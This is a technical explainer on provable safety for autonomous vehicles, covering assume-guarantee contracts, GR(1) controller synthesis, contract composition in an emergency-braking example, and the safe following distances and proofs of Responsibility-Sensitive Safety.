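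The safety filter in *SC3BF* (Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu, 2026) assumes that obstacles move at a constant velocity. It changes the planner's command as little as possible while keeping the robot within a set of states treated as safe in the proof. Under that assumption, the robot never touches the obstacle, even when the robot is stationary, which is a stronger guarantee than passive safety. But a driver who slows down for a bend breaks the assumption, whereas the model of Mitsch and colleagues allows drivers to brake and swerve freely.

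Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu tested the filter on a small simulated robot with a top speed of 3.5 metres a second, among obstacles that actually kept a constant velocity. With the better of their two versions, the robot reached its goal in 92 per cent of runs with 20 obstacles, but only 27 per cent with 100. In the other runs, the robot hit something, ran out of time or stopped being able to continue because the filter could not find a safe command. Their proof covers one obstacle, and a command that avoids one obstacle may lead the robot into another. The test also ran in discrete time steps, while the proof assumes continuous control.

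Sah, Banday and Keshavan (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles*, explain that a filter based on an obstacle's current velocity can keep satisfying its own constraint after the obstacle turns or accelerates, even though the robot is no longer safe. Their alternative allows obstacles to manoeuvre within known limits on speed, acceleration and turning rate. It excludes some states from the safe set in advance, so that the robot keeps enough room for the worst manoeuvre within those limits.

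The proof also requires that the robot can accelerate and steer well enough to counter the obstacle's manoeuvres, much as the pursuit games depended on which vehicle was more agile. If the robot doesn't know an obstacle's limits, it estimates them from recent observations, and the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. The estimate seems least reliable when a driver who has been driving gently suddenly swerves. In dense surroundings, the strict version can also leave the robot with no allowed command, so Sah and colleagues offer versions that discourage violations instead of forbidding them.

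A layer that waits for a hazard to appear may have few options left besides braking. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a highway planner that makes a cautious stop after it detects another car cutting in. This could create the same danger for the traffic behind as the stop in front of the lorry. The review contrasts this planner with one that prepares for both possibilities before it is clear whether the other car will cut in. The second planner follows a path that suits either outcome until it can detect which one is happening, much as the car behind the van could wait half a second before choosing a lane. This can avoid an unnecessary stop, but the planner prepares only for the behaviours its designers have included.

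## How does an assume-guarantee specification limit the promise?

The runtime safety layers and the four guarantees of Mitsch and colleagues hold only while other road users stay within some limit. An assume-guarantee specification includes that limit in the formula the controller must satisfy. Engineers can then calculate whether any controller could keep the promise, and how much closer to other road users the car could drive under stronger assumptions about their behavior.

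### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A restricts what the environment does, and the guarantee G specifies what the component must achieve whenever A holds. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compare contracts to the datasheet of an engineering part. A pump's datasheet, for example, might guarantee a certain flow if the supply voltage stays within a certain range. An environment is valid if it satisfies A, and a component is a valid implementation if it satisfies A ⇒ G (A implies G).

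An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so a component breaches its contract only in a run where A holds and G fails. For passive safety, A is the assumption that no obstacle moves faster than V. If a motorcycle exceeds V and hits the moving car, the car hasn't breached this contract.

In the notation used for absolute safety, the new claim is ∃f ∀e: A ⇒ G in run(f, e). One strategy must still work against every behaviour of the environment, but it now succeeds automatically against behaviours that break A. Absolute safety is the special case in which A excludes nothing. If A never holds, every controller meets the contract, even one that causes collisions.

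In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) say that one contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more. More exactly, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A′ implies A and, whenever A′ holds, G implies G′. If one passively safe car allows for obstacles moving at up to 25 metres a second and another allows for up to 15, the first car's contract refines the second's, so the first car can replace the second anywhere.

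Many contracts can't be ranked in this way. For example, one brake contract might guarantee a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on dry roads only, while another guarantees 5 on both dry and wet roads. The first assumes more and the second guarantees less on dry roads, so neither refines the other. The better choice depends on where the car will drive.

Refinement lets a manufacturer replace a part without reverifying the whole car. Sharf and colleagues contrast this with verifying a system as a single block, where even a tiny change to one component means verifying everything again.

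The idea goes back to Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy, who published *Proofs of Networks of Processes* in 1981. They wanted to prove facts about a network of programs that exchange messages, using only a separate specification for each program. Each program meets its specification only if the others meet theirs, so a proof can easily become circular.

Two cars driving side by side have the same problem. Each promises to stay in its lane provided that the other stays in its own. If both leave their lanes at the outset, both assumptions are false, so neither car has breached its contract. Wiltsche describes this problem for robots that follow a communication protocol, which may all do anything if their mutual promises are formalised naively and none of them keeps its promise at the start.

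Misra and Chandy avoided this circularity by ordering the promises in time. Each program must satisfy its guarantee at the start. If its assumption has held up to some message, its guarantee must hold up to that message and immediately after it. The two cars must each stay in their lane for one step longer than they have seen the other do so. Neither can leave first, and they can't leave together, so by induction both stay in their lanes.

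### Finding a controller by playing a game

Mitsch and colleagues designed their controllers by hand and then proved them correct. Reactive synthesis computes a controller automatically from a logical specification. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) explains that manual design is difficult because the designer has to anticipate every possible behaviour of the environment and prepare a response to each. A synthesis algorithm does this by solving a game that the environment wins if the specification is violated. But if the specification leaves something out, the controller may too, and Wiltsche notes that synthesis moves the effort of validation to the specification.

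A small game illustrates the calculation. A car follows a leader in a single lane. The car's speed v is 0, 1 or 2 and changes by at most 1 in a step. The leader's speed is w, and the gap between the two cars is g. In each step the cars choose new speeds v′ and w′, and the gap becomes g + w′ − v′. A gap of 0 or less is a collision.

The algorithm starts with all states in which g is at least 1. It then removes every state from which the leader can make a move that prevents the car from reaching a remaining state. These removals may cause other states to fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats it until a pass removes nothing. The remaining states are the winning region. For each of these states and each move by the leader, the car has a reply that keeps it in the region, and a table of those replies is a controller.

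The car's safest move in this game is always to brake as hard as it can, so the result depends on what the leader is allowed to do, not on whether the car sees the leader's new speed before choosing its own.

**The leader may reverse.** Suppose the leader's speed w can be as low as −1, while the car can't reverse. If the leader keeps backing up at speed 1, the gap shrinks by at least 1 in every step, even when the car has stopped. The first pass removes every state with a gap of 1. It also removes the state with v = 2 and a gap of 2, because the car can slow only to 1 and the gap falls to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Each further pass removes one more unit of gap. If the model allows gaps of up to 10, no states are left after ten passes. If gaps can be of any size, the passes never end, but each state is removed in one of them. In both cases the winning region is empty, so the specification is unrealizable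 from every starting position.

**The leader never reverses.** Now w is 0, 1 or 2, and the leader can change speed by any amount from one step to the next. A car at speed 0 or 1 can be at a standstill in the next step, so the gap can't shrink and a gap of 1 is enough. A car at speed 2 can slow only to 1. If the leader stops dead, the gap falls by 1 before the car can stop, so the first pass removes the state with v = 2 and g = 1. With v = 2 and g = 2, the car slows to 1, still has a gap of at least 1, and stops in the following step. The second pass therefore removes nothing, and the calculation ends.

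**The leader never reverses and slows by at most 1 a step.** Under this assumption, the state v = 2, w = 2 and g = 1 is winning, though it was losing when the leader could stop instantly. The car slows to 1, and the leader can't go below 1 in the same step, so the gap is still at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The car stops in the next step, and the gap stays at 1 or more. A car at speed 2 still needs a gap of 2 if the leader's speed is 0 or 1, because the leader can then be stationary one step later.

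| What the car may assume about the leader | Gap needed at speed 0 or 1 | Gap needed at speed 2, leader at 0 or 1 | Gap needed at speed 2, leader at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may reverse | No gap is enough | No gap is enough | No gap is enough |
| It never reverses | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| It never reverses, and slows by at most 1 a step | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Stronger assumptions let the car follow more closely, because each one rules out something the leader could do. When both vehicles travel at full speed, assuming a limit on the leader's braking halves the gap the car needs, which matters a great deal on a crowded road. But stronger assumptions make the promise weaker. If the leader runs into a stationary lorry, it stops faster than its brakes could stop it, and a car following at a gap of 1 hits it.

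### An assumption that does no work

Sharf and colleagues consider a version of the same problem in which speeds vary continuously. Their contract assumes that the leader's acceleration stays between −9.8 and 9.8 metres per second squared, and requires the follower to always keep a gap of at least 2 seconds' travel at its current speed. They check that a particular follower meets the contract by solving two small optimisation problems, which is far quicker than exploring states one by one.

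Substituting the controller into the equations of motion shows that the limit on the leader's acceleration isn't needed. In every 0.1-second step, the controller sets the follower's speed so that the next gap exceeds the required one by exactly 0.2 metres, however hard the leader brakes. It can always do this because the model doesn't limit the follower's braking.

The assumption also bounds the leader's acceleration but not its speed, which the gap game showed to be decisive. If the leader reverses steadily at 5 metres a second, the follower ends up reversing at the same speed. Two seconds' travel at that speed counts as −10 metres, so a gap of −9.8 metres satisfies the inequality and the follower meets its contract, although the two cars collided long before.

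Sharf and colleagues use the example to demonstrate their calculation method. In ordinary forward driving, the inequality keeps the cars apart. A realistic version would have to rule out reversing and limit how hard the follower can brake. The leader's braking would then matter as it does in the gap game.

### The GR(1) form

A car can win the gap game from any winning state by braking to a halt and never moving again. To demand progress too, engineers often write specifications in GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity(1). In the notation of Narter and colleagues, such a specification has the form

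(φ_init ∧ □φ_inv ∧ □◇φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇φₘ) ⇒ (ψ_init ∧ □ψ_inv ∧ □◇ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇ψₙ).

The left side is the assumption and the right side the guarantee, and the symbol ∧ means "and". Initial clauses describe the start of the run. Invariant clauses hold at every step, and may relate one step to the next. Recurrence clauses begin with □◇, "always eventually", which means that something happens infinitely often. The gap game with a progress requirement looks like this:

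| Clause | Assumption about the leader and the start | Guarantee by the car |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The gap is at least 1 | The car is stationary |
| Invariant | The leader never reverses | The gap stays at 1 or more, and the car's speed changes by at most 1 a step |
| Recurrence | The leader moves infinitely often | The car moves infinitely often |

This specification is realizable. The car waits until the gap is at least 2, moves forward at speed 1 for one step, stops, and waits again. Whenever the leader moves while the car is waiting, the gap grows, so the car can always move again eventually. Without the recurrence assumption, the leader could park forever. A car that started with a gap of 10 could then move in at most nine steps before it had no room left, and no controller could keep the promise.

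Like other liveness properties, recurrence clauses set no deadline. A leader that moves forward once a year satisfies the assumption, and the car behind it may take just as long. A designer can add a time limit by including a counter among the variables, which increases the number of states.

The algorithm still removes losing states, but it now uses three nested loops. The innermost loop finds states where the car can safely wait while the leader is failing to meet one of its recurrence assumptions. The middle loop works outwards from a goal, such as "the car is moving", and collects the states from which the car can either get closer to the goal or wait in this way. The outer loop discards the states that the middle loop could not collect and repeats the process, because the car must be able to reach its goals again and again. If there are several goals, the controller works towards each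 in turn.

### What synthesis costs

GR(1) is part of a wider language, linear temporal logic (LTL), which lets a designer combine "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" freely. *Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis* (2010) cites a 1989 result of Pnueli and Rosner that synthesis from full LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. For example, the doubly exponential function 2 to the power 2ⁿ rises from about 4 billion when n is 5 to about 18 billion billion when n is 6.

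For GR(1), the same paper credits Piterman and others with a 2006 algorithm whose running time is cubic in the number of states. Doubling the number of states multiplies the worst-case time by eight, which is still a large saving over the double exponential time for full LTL. But *Generalised Rabin(1) synthesis* also mentions researchers who argue that practical specifications rarely reach the double exponential. Some methods for full LTL try to exploit this. For example, bounded synthesis, described in *Reactive Synthesis*, looks for a very small controller and raises the size limit only when it finds none.

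Even a cubic algorithm can take too long when the number of states is enormous. The gap game with gaps from 1 to 10 and three forward speeds for each vehicle has 90 states. Adding one more vehicle, with ten possible positions and three speeds, raises that to 2,700 and multiplies the cubic bound by 27,000. In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray point out that a system with only ten variables, each taking ten values, may need a controller with 10¹⁰ states, and they call this state explosion the main limitation of the method. Designers have used GR(1) synthesis successfully for digital hardware, such as the arbiter that controls which part of a chip may use a shared connection, but a road has far more possible states than such a circuit.

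### Early controllers for urban driving

In 2009, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, then at the California Institute of Technology, presented a method for reducing this problem. They observe that whether an autonomous car behaves correctly at an intersection depends on what the other cars do, including which arrives first, so they write their specifications in the GR(1) form. If no controller can meet the specification, the synthesis tool shows the designer a starting state from which the environment can always force the system to violate it.

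The algorithm needs a finite number of states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously, so Wongpiromsarn and colleagues divide the possible positions and speeds into cells. A discrete planner chooses a sequence of cells that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does, and a continuous controller steers the vehicle from cell to cell.

The planner may use a move between two cells only if the vehicle can make it from every point of the starting cell without leaving those two cells. When the move works from only part of a cell, the algorithm splits the cell into the part where it works and the part where it doesn't. The calculation is cautious and sometimes rejects a move that the vehicle could make. A result of "unrealizable" may therefore be due to how the designers drew the cells rather than to the traffic.

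Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray limit the number of states by replacing the single large game with a set of smaller ones. The car follows a plan for the stretch just ahead and switches to the next plan as it advances, an approach control engineers call a receding horizon. The later journal version, *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (2010), adds a component that chooses the sequence of short-term goals so that solving the smaller games also achieves the overall task.

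In their urban example, a car drives around a small network of two-lane roads with obstacles on them. The car must avoid collisions, keep to its own lane unless something blocks it, and enter an intersection only when it is clear. The assumptions include that no obstacle ever blocks the whole road, that the car detects each obstacle before getting too close to it, and that every intersection is clear infinitely often.

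Safety requires detecting obstacles in time, which depends on the road as well as the sensors, since a child can run out from behind a parked van. The other two assumptions are needed for progress. A car facing a blocked road or a permanently occupied intersection can stop safely but can't complete its journey.

Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli, in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments*, extended the approach to live traffic. They wrote rules for collision avoidance, separation between vehicles, speed limits, lane following, passing, merging and precedence at intersections, and synthesised a controller that obeys them. Their guarantee covers any road and traffic conditions that satisfy "certain assumptions", so it is still conditional. It is stronger than a guarantee of collision avoidance alone because it covers more rules, but some of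 those rules can be kept only if other drivers cooperate, since a car can't merge if nobody ever leaves a gap.

### Building the promise from parts

Bozga and Sifakis consider synthesis of limited practical value because it requires so much computation. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), they describe contracts as an alternative. Engineers give each component its own contract, verify the components one at a time, and derive the behaviour of the whole system from the contracts.

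Narter and colleagues' emergency-braking example has three such components. A safety supervisor reads the distance d to an obstacle and issues a speed command u. The vehicle turns the command into an actual speed v. A clearance predictor estimates how much room will be left after one second. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

| Component | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
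|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The obstacle starts 20 to 30 metres away and is never more than 30 away; conditions are "urgent" up to 10 metres, "warning" from there to 15, and "clear" beyond; they are clear infinitely often | It is always in exactly one mode: moving, decelerating or stopped; it stops if conditions are urgent, decelerates on a warning unless already stopped, and otherwise moves; it is in moving mode infinitely often |
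| Vehicle | Commands lie between 0 and 6: exactly 0 for stopping, at most 3 for decelerating and at least 2 for moving; the supervisor commands motion infinitely often | Its speed is never negative and, one step later, is within 0.5 of the command |
| Predictor | Nothing | The predicted clearance is the current distance minus what the car covers in the next second at its new speed |

The study from which Narter and colleagues adapted the example assumed separately that conditions are infinitely often not urgent and infinitely often not at the warning level. Conditions that alternate forever between urgent and warning would satisfy both assumptions, yet the car could never move. Narter and colleagues therefore use a recurrence assumption for the supervisor that requires both to be absent at the same moment, infinitely often.

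To compose the contracts, their software tries to satisfy each component's assumptions with the guarantees of the others. For example, the vehicle assumes that the supervisor commands motion infinitely often, and the supervisor guarantees this, so nothing outside the car has to provide it. Any assumption that the components can't satisfy for each other becomes an assumption about the environment. The software also eliminates internal quantities, such as u, so that the final contract mentions only what can be observed from outside. For an assumption, this means finding a condition on the environment that makes every command the supervisor might issue acceptable to the vehicle.

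The composition requires the obstacle to be at least 20 metres away whenever conditions are clear, a requirement that appears in none of the three contracts. In clear conditions, the supervisor may issue any command between d/10 and d/5. At 18 metres, that range is 1.8 to 3.6. The vehicle's contract guarantees nothing for a moving command below 2, so a command of 1.8 satisfies the supervisor's contract but breaks the vehicle's assumption. Each contract is sensible on its own, so an engineer who checked the components separately could easily miss the mismatch.

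Taken literally, the new condition means the obstacle must never be between 15 and 20 metres away, because every distance beyond 15 metres counts as clear and clear now requires at least 20. Suppose the car approaches a parked vehicle from 20 metres. Its command is at most 4 and its speed at most 4.5, so by the predictor's formula it is still at least 15.5 metres away a second later. Starting further back doesn't help, because the car can't cross the whole 15-to-20-metre band in one step. An ordinary approach to a parked vehicle therefore breaks the assumption, and the composed contract no longer guarantees anything.

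The sensible repair is to change the supervisor so that it never commands less than 2 in clear conditions. This removes the mismatch and lets the obstacle be at any distance. Beyond 15 metres, the upper limit of d/5 is above 3, so the supervisor can always issue such a command. Composition finds a condition that would make the parts compatible, but an engineer has to decide whether to require it of the environment or redesign a part.

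Narter and colleagues also work in the opposite direction, fixing the vehicle and a target for the whole system, then computing what a supervisor would have to satisfy. They call this operation the quotient. Their target requires at least 1 metre of predicted clearance and, in clear conditions, a speed of at least 1.5 infinitely often. Since the vehicle may exceed its command by 0.5, the supervisor must never command more than d − 1.5. The quotient also includes the minimum of 2 for moving commands. Computing the composition and the quotient together took less than a second.

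The braking thresholds of 10 and 15 metres come from the earlier study, while Narter and colleagues chose the other numbers for illustration. The predictor subtracts only the car's own movement, so the clearance it predicts is right for a stationary obstacle but too large for one coming towards the car. The composed contract bounds this predicted clearance, and the designers would need a further assumption about how fast the obstacle moves to bound the real distance.

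### Contracts between vehicles

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) describes contracts for every vehicle and for a central program that coordinates them. In each cycle, the program gives every vehicle a stretch of free road ahead. The vehicle's contract is to stay within its stretch, assuming that at the start of the cycle it can brake in time to do so. The program's contract is to hand out new stretches that don't overlap, assuming that the old ones didn't overlap and that every vehicle stayed within its own. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes for the next cycle, much as in Misra and Chandy's rule, so by induction no two vehicles ever collide.

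The approach works because every vehicle has a contract and a controller that meets it. It could suit a warehouse or a port where one operator runs all the vehicles. But on a public road, the driver behind has not agreed to a contract and receives no instructions from a central program.

In their 2024 paper, Bozga and Sifakis dropped the central program and had each car work out its own free space from what it can see and from the traffic rules. The car keeps that space safe on the assumption that other road users there obey the traffic regulations. They show that if the car drives safely in each basic type of situation (following a road, merging and crossing a junction), it drives safely over a whole journey, provided the transitions between situations meet some conditions.

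Other drivers have not agreed to any contract, so the specification instead assumes that they obey the traffic regulations. This is a much stronger assumption than a top speed, since it also rules out running a red light or pulling out from a side road without giving way. Its advantage is that drivers know the rules and have a legal duty to follow them. But a rule to keep a safe distance or give way doesn't specify how hard the car in front might brake, and in the gap game the controller needed a number for this before the car could follow at a gap of 1.

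## How does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety bound what other drivers may do?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is one attempt to put numbers on limits that traffic rules leave vague, such as how hard the car in front might brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt somebody. Drivers assume that others will stay within reasonable limits, because anyone who prepared for the worst that everyone else might do could not drive at all.

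It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Each rule can be read as an assume-guarantee contract. The first assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than a stated limit B and never drives backwards, and guarantees that the car behind never hits the car in front. To meet this guarantee, the car behind must respond within a known time and be able to brake at a known minimum rate.

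### The safe following distance

Suppose the car is travelling at speed v_r and the leader at v_f when the leader suddenly brakes at its limit B. The car takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it is accelerating at its maximum rate a during that time, so it covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b, the least braking it can count on, and needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop. Meanwhile the leader travels v_f²/2B before it stops. For the car to stop behind the leader, the gap at the start must be at least

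d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B.

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, which is enough as long as b is smaller than B. Once the cars are travelling at the same speed, the leader slows faster than the car behind, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The self-driving car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 3 metres per second squared during that time, and can then brake at 4 or more. It travels at most 15.4 metres before it starts to brake and another 124 metres while braking, a total of 139.4 metres. The gap it needs is that total minus the distance the car ahead is assumed to travel while stopping.

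| Hardest braking assumed of the leader | Distance in which the leader stops | Gap the car needs | Gap in seconds of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 metres per second squared | 75 metres | 64 metres | 2.1 |
| 8 metres per second squared | 56 metres | 83 metres | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 metres | 139 metres | 4.6 |

If vehicles in front could brake without limit, the car would have to treat each one as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because traffic couldn't flow normally. They point out that highway drivers often follow at well under 1.5 seconds, which is much closer than any gap in the table. The required gap also depends heavily on the car's own brakes. If the car could count on braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the 83-metre gap would fall to 42 metres.

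The assumption about braking makes RSS far less restrictive than passive safety. In the earlier motorway example, passive safety required a gap of about 163 metres at 25 metres per second. RSS requires only 16 metres if the car in front is travelling at the same speed and brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared.

### The proper response, and why it works

In a single lane, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. A crash may not be close, since the leader may be driving steadily, but the car must begin the proper response that RSS prescribes. For the first ρ seconds, the car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If the car is standing still, it must not set off. At all other times, RSS does not restrict the planning software.

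Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the leader:

1. The car starts at rest and sets off only when the gap is safe. It can't have hit the leader before then, because the leader never reverses.
2. From a moment when the gap is safe, look for the next moment t_b at which the situation becomes dangerous. If there isn't one, the cars never collide, because a gap has to become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing.
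3. If there is one, the car begins its proper response at t_b. Let t_e be the first moment afterwards when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.
4. The cars don't collide between t_b and t_e. At t_b the gap was just long enough for the worst case in the formula, and since then neither car has done anything worse than the formula allows.
5. If the gap is safe at t_e, the argument returns to step 2. If the car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before setting off, and the argument returns to step 2 from there.

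**Step 4 fails if the leader brakes harder than B.** The 83-metre gap assumes that B is 8 metres per second squared. If the leader brakes at 9, it stops in 50 metres instead of 56. In the worst case, the car behind needs 6 metres more than it has and hits the leader at about 7 metres a second, even though it has done everything the rule requires.

### More than one lane

On a wider road, the car also needs a safe distance to the side. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that two neighbouring cars swerve towards each other at a maximum sideways acceleration for the response time, then slow their sideways motion at a minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance must leave a small margin between them. If the response time is half a second and the sideways acceleration and deceleration are both 1 metre per second squared, two cars that start out driving straight need half a metre plus the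 margin. RSS therefore allows a car to drive alongside another at full speed, which passive safety rules out.

A situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and both must then stop any sideways drift. If one car is directly behind another, they are already too close sideways, so the rear car must brake when the gap ahead becomes too short.

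The controller works out its response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit. Checking obstacles one at a time can miss a trap, as Fraichard's trash compactor showed. RSS avoids this by making every basic response a form of slowing down along the car's own route, so braking for one car never prevents braking for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a car to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind, but left this out because it could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front. The leader's main duty to the car behind is therefore not to brake harder than B.

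When two cars drive towards each other, both must brake, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, or 279 metres with the illustrative values above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the driver on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. For pedestrians they use lower limits on acceleration. Someone standing in a residential street, with a response time of half a second and limits of 2 metres per second squared, could move half a metre before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside that radius. At a crossing where the car has a green light, it may assume that a waiting pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out anyway, the car must brake, but under RSS it isn't responsible if there was no longer room to stop. Where the car can't see, it must allow for a hidden road user at every point, but not for one moving unreasonably fast, so it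 may assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run out. That is a much bolder assumption than a limit on braking, because children do run out and haven't agreed to follow any such rule.

### If everybody complied

Most limits in RSS are ones that one driver assumes and another must obey. For example, the rear driver assumes that the lead driver won't brake harder than B, and the rules forbid the lead driver from doing so. If all road users followed the rules, everyone's assumptions would be true, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would happen. They call this result "utopia". The proof applies the induction above to every pair of cars, and avoids circular reasoning in the same way as Misra and Chandy's rule.

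Hidden vehicles need an extra argument. Suppose a leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the car behind, which hadn't seen the obstacle, runs into it. The car behind broke no rule, because it had kept a safe distance from the leader and RSS allowed it to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader broke that rule but wasn't in the crash. The utopia result still holds, because this crash can't happen unless somebody breaks a rule.

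The result offers little protection in mixed traffic, since a driver who ignores the rules can still hit a boxed-in car that obeys them all. But it does establish that the rules prevent collisions when everyone follows them, which isn't true of every plausible set of traffic rules. So when two cars that can see each other collide, at least one has broken a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to assign responsibility, though critics dispute whether a car that is never responsible for a collision is therefore safe.

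### Proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians wrote the original proofs for human readers, who can miss a gap in an argument. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff redid them in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a step only if it follows logically from what came before. HOL-CSP is an Isabelle/HOL version of Tony Hoare's language for describing interacting processes. In their model, each vehicle is a process that repeatedly observes the positions and speeds of all the others and chooses an acceleration.

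They found errors in the paper's proof. In their account, it infers that two cars haven't collided from the fact that the leader is in front at both the start and the end of an interval. That isn't enough, because the positions could cross in between and then cross back. The conclusion was still correct, and they proved it by showing that one condition holds at every moment:

gap > v_r²/2b − v_f²/2B,

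or simply gap > 0 if the right-hand side is negative. In words, if both cars braked now, the car at b and the leader at B, the car would stop in time. With the illustrative values and a leader limited to 8 metres per second squared, this takes up 56 of the 83 metres. The other 27 allow for the response time.

Crisafulli and colleagues give proofs for two cars in a lane, any number of cars in a lane, and sideways distances. The basic proof needed 700 lines for its central condition, and extending it to any number of cars took only about 100 more. The sideways proof was harder, with 64 separate cases, because cars can drift in either direction, while the rule for following another car deals only with forward motion. All the proofs assume perfect sensors, vehicles that stay in their lanes, and drivers who all follow the same strategy.

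They also proved a less cautious version, RSS+. The original formula assumes the car accelerates as hard as it can throughout the response time, even if it is cruising. RSS+ uses the acceleration the car has chosen. In the 30-metres-a-second example, a car holding its speed would need a gap of 71 metres instead of 83. A car using RSS+ can also ease off gradually as the gap closes, rather than alternate between braking and accelerating.

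In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used differential dynamic logic, in which Mitsch and others had proved the robot guarantees, to prove that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions. The proof covers cars following each other and cars driving towards each other, but leaves the sideways rule for later work. They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible, because if the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted sequence of actions ends in a collision. RSS+ can use a shorter distance only because it forbids the car to accelerate harder than that distance allows.

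Strauss and Mitsch's software translates the verified controllers into Python and generates monitors that raise an alarm when a car's behaviour no longer fits the model. Such checks are useful because small programming changes can invalidate a proof. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes five models of a related in-lane driving feature and reports that subtle changes in the decision logic created new dangerous cases.

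### How hard can a car brake?

The machine-checked proofs keep the braking limits as symbols, so somebody still has to supply the numbers. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) argues that nobody can know those values exactly. Intel funded the work, employed Weast, and was then testing RSS in a fleet it ran with Mobileye, so the criticism came from people who wanted the model to succeed.

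How hard the leader can brake depends on its brakes, its tyres and the strength of its driver's leg. Most vehicles can't brake harder than 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), but owners can fit better brakes and tyres, and some tyre materials grip well enough to allow harder braking. The self-driving car may brake less hard than expected because its brakes have overheated or got wet, or because its tyres are cold or worn. Hills also reduce braking, as do bends, because a tyre that is helping the car to turn has less grip left for stopping.

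Average road conditions don't determine braking distance either, since it depends on the particular strip of road under each tyre. Koopman and colleagues describe a lead car braking on a track that traffic has cleared through the snow, while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

Safe distances were calculated for two cars travelling at 25 metres a second, with a response time of half a second, using the worst value for each range of braking.

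| The car's own braking | The leader's braking | Gap the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g or more | Up to 0.3 g | 1.4 metres |
| 0.6 to 1 g | 0.7 to 1 g | 40.5 metres |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 0.7 to 1 g | 100 metres |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 1 g or more, with no upper limit | 727 metres |

A car would be unusable on a dry summer road if it always prepared for the last row, and dangerous on ice if it always assumed the second row.

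The first row also needed a correction to the formula. If the car brakes better than the leader, the two can collide while both are still moving, even though the car would have stopped further back. For example, if both are travelling at 30 metres a second, the leader brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared and the car can count on 8, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres during the car's half-second response and for a short time afterwards. The original proof had assumed that the car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's maximum, so it did not cover this case. The missing distance is small, but a car that relied on the formula alone could drive with no gap behind a lorry with poor brakes.

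Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, which they call micro operational design domains. One might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another a steep hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case in each set, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. The car can also use prior knowledge, such as preparing for ice near a bridge in freezing weather before it detects any.

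This keeps the proofs intact and confines the uncertainty to whether the car has picked the right set. That choice is still difficult, and if the car mistakes an icy road for a wet one, its proof applies to a wet road and not to the one it is on. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching for later work, but separating the proofs from the choice of set is still useful because testers can measure how often the car picks the wrong one.

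### Who should choose the limits?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the car behind can't know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. Assuming a higher braking limit B covers more lead cars but makes the car behind drive more defensively, so they argue that regulators should set reasonable values. These could differ between human and automated drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

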